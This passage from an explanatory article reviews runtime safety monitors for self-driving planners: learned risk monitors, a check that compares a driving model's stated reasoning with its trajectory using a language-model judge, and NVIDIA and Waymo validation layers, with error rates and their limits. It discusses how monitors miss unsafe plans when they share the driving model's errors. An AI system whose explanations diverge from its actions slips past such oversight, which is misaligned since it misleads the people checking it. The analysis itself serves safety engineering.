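Circles of radius $R$ cover the car, and $d$ is the distance from a circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. The penalty is zero while the circle is clear of the obstacle and rises steeply once they overlap. The monitor learns to predict which trajectories will have a high penalty and combines this prediction with the planner's confidence. It treats a plan as safe only if the scene is familiar and the predicted risk is low.

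When Wang and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to catch 95% of at-fault collisions, it also flagged about 58% of the cases without one, compared with 83% when it used the planner's confidence alone. At the 58% rate, if 20 out of 1,000 cases ended in an at-fault collision, the monitor would catch 19 of them and raise about 568 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 31 would be correct. The familiarity test, when set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, also accepted about 61% of unfamiliar ones.

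Wang and colleagues also report that the two parts together find 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, but they count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drives through it without a violation. The figure also doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor with these error rates could not be allowed to brake the car. It could still help developers choose recordings for further training, another use that Wang and colleagues propose.

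### Comparing a model's reasoning with its trajectory

Some newer driving models also produce a short explanation of what they are about to do. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) uses these explanations as a check on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead" and then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 s. If the explanation describes slowing down but the trajectory speeds up, at least one of them is wrong.

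Comparing an explanation with a trajectory is hard because a trajectory is only a series of positions. In one case, the explanation was that the car would move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The two were consistent because the road curved to the right, and relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left. The best version of the monitor therefore uses a map to calculate the car's position in its lane. It gives this position and the explanation to a language model, which scores how well they match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

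Yu and colleagues collected 150 explanations with their trajectories and judged them by hand. They first removed 50 unreliable explanations, most of which described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the remaining 100 trajectories, 26 did not match their explanations. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of these 26 and raised 4 false alarms on the other 74.

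An inconsistent plan is not necessarily dangerous, so Yu and colleagues also labelled which trajectories were unsafe:

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: another road user is within about 2 s of travel | 4 | 33 |
| Learned detector of unusual camera images | 3 | 16 |
| Explanation compared with the raw trajectory | 5 | 28 |
| Explanation compared with the position in the lane | 7 | 18 |

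The lane-based monitor did best at catching unsafe plans, but the test included only nine, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. It flagged 7 of the 15 unsafe plans in a separate set from hazardous scenes. Yu and colleagues describe the first two monitors in the table as simple reference points, so these results do not show that comparing explanations is better than a well-designed set of rules.

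The false alarms would be a serious problem in a car. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, so if the monitor flagged 20% of safe plans, it would raise a false alarm about every half second. The rate in ordinary driving may be lower, because the benchmark deliberately includes unusual scenes. In a test with a smaller judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were right from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of inconsistencies caught from 88% to 60%.

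Speed is another obstacle. One large language model took 3.75 s per check, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 75 m. A model designed to choose between fixed answers took 0.1 s, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 consistent plans. Yu and colleagues do not give a time for Claude Opus 5.5. They ran all the tests on stored data, so nobody has yet measured whether acting on the alarms makes driving safer.

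A more basic limitation is that the explanation and the trajectory come from the same model. If the model overestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead, it can explain that the road is clear and plan to hold 20 m/s. The monitor accepts the plan because it matches the explanation. A third of the explanations in Yu and colleagues' data were unreliable. They removed these by hand, but a car would have to do so by itself.

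### The cost of a learned checker

Engineers can prove that a 32-line monitor implements its specification, but not that a learned monitor does, for the same reasons they cannot prove it for the driving network. No formula defines an unfamiliar scene or a reasonable explanation, so developers can only test the monitor on examples and count its errors. Those counts may not hold in a new city or after a planner update.

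A learned monitor can also share the driving software's mistakes. Wang and colleagues' monitor reads the planner's summary of the scene, so it cannot react to a pedestrian missing from that summary.

Developers can limit the damage by letting the monitor reject plans but not approve any that a fixed rule has rejected. The fixed rules then keep whatever guarantees they had, and a mistake by the monitor can cause only an unnecessary fallback. This makes more sense when the fallback is mild, such as slowing down slightly, than when every false alarm triggers an emergency stop.

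### What NVIDIA and Waymo run

NVIDIA (2025) combines a learned end-to-end driving model with a more traditional modular system that has separate perception, prediction and planning. In its diagram, signals about anomalies and uncertainty, together with "safety guardrails", determine whether the car follows the end-to-end model's plan or a fallback plan.

The design is already in a production car. NVIDIA describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end system for the main driving with a "parallel classical safety stack" beside it. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a person is still responsible for watching the road. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares announces the same arrangement for robotaxis planned with Uber, in which no person will have that responsibility. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated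 on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts.

A second system with its own perception could catch errors that a shared object list would hide. How many it catches depends on how different the two systems are. In NVIDIA's diagram, both appear to use the same sensor data, so fog or a dirty camera could affect both, and the classical system may contain networks trained on similar recordings. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on Alpamayo "independent" but doesn't report how often they and Alpamayo fail together. The company publishes other figures, such as more than 22,000 safety monitors and 7 million lines of safety-assessed code. These reflect the amount of work done, not how many dangerous plans the checks stop or how many safe ones they reject.

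Waymo has made the firmest public commitment to a checker. In August 2026, it called its validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars and described it as a separate system that checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo does not explain how the fixed limits and the learned parts fit together. Perhaps a network predicts what other road users will do, and a fixed rule then tests the distance to them. If so, engineers could verify the rule but not the prediction it depends on.

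The validation layer may also be less separate from the driving model than it sounds. In Waymo's December 2025 description, the final part of its main driving model generates both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the plan and the check. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often the model and the validation layer fail on the same scene.

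Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, which is much stronger evidence than anything in the simulator studies. But that figure covers the whole system, including its sensors, its maps and the choice of where to drive, so it does not show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo's two descriptions give no miss or false-alarm rate for that layer. The recalls over closed freeway lanes show that some bad plans got past whatever checks were running.

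### The case for end-to-end driving

Supporters of end-to-end driving would rather improve the driving model than add parts around it. They mainly argue that when training corrects the whole network, as in Tesla's system, it learns to perceive whatever matters for driving. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes Huang making a similar point about Alpamayo, which NVIDIA trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out".

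A hand-designed object list, by contrast, includes only the details its designers thought to include. It may give a pedestrian's position and speed but omit that they are looking at a phone. Waymo accepts much of this argument, even though it rejects pure end-to-end driving. It calls the older approach of many specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and prefers large models that let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. This is a good argument against relying on rules to drive, since a network trained on thousands of roadworks may well recognise a closed lane that no geometric check would flag.

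It is a weaker argument against having a checker. NVIDIA trains its model end to end and still runs a classical system beside it, and openpilot limits its network's steering commands without changing how the network learns. End-to-end learning and runtime checking conflict only when the checker needs something the network does not produce. *Certified Control* assumes that the driving software can justify its actions with evidence, which a network that outputs only steering commands cannot do. Waymo similarly objects that it is hard to understand how such networks reach a decision. Alpamayo's explanations are meant to provide something to check, but a third of those Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable.

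A poor fallback also makes the car worse, as it did when Sima and colleagues' planner almost stopped moving. But a developer that drops the checker has to show by testing alone that the network is safe. Koopman and Wagner calculated that this takes hundreds of millions of miles, and *Certified Control* adds that any change to the software invalidates the miles already driven. A company whose checker is a network faces much the same problem, because it has to test how often the driving network and the checker fail together.
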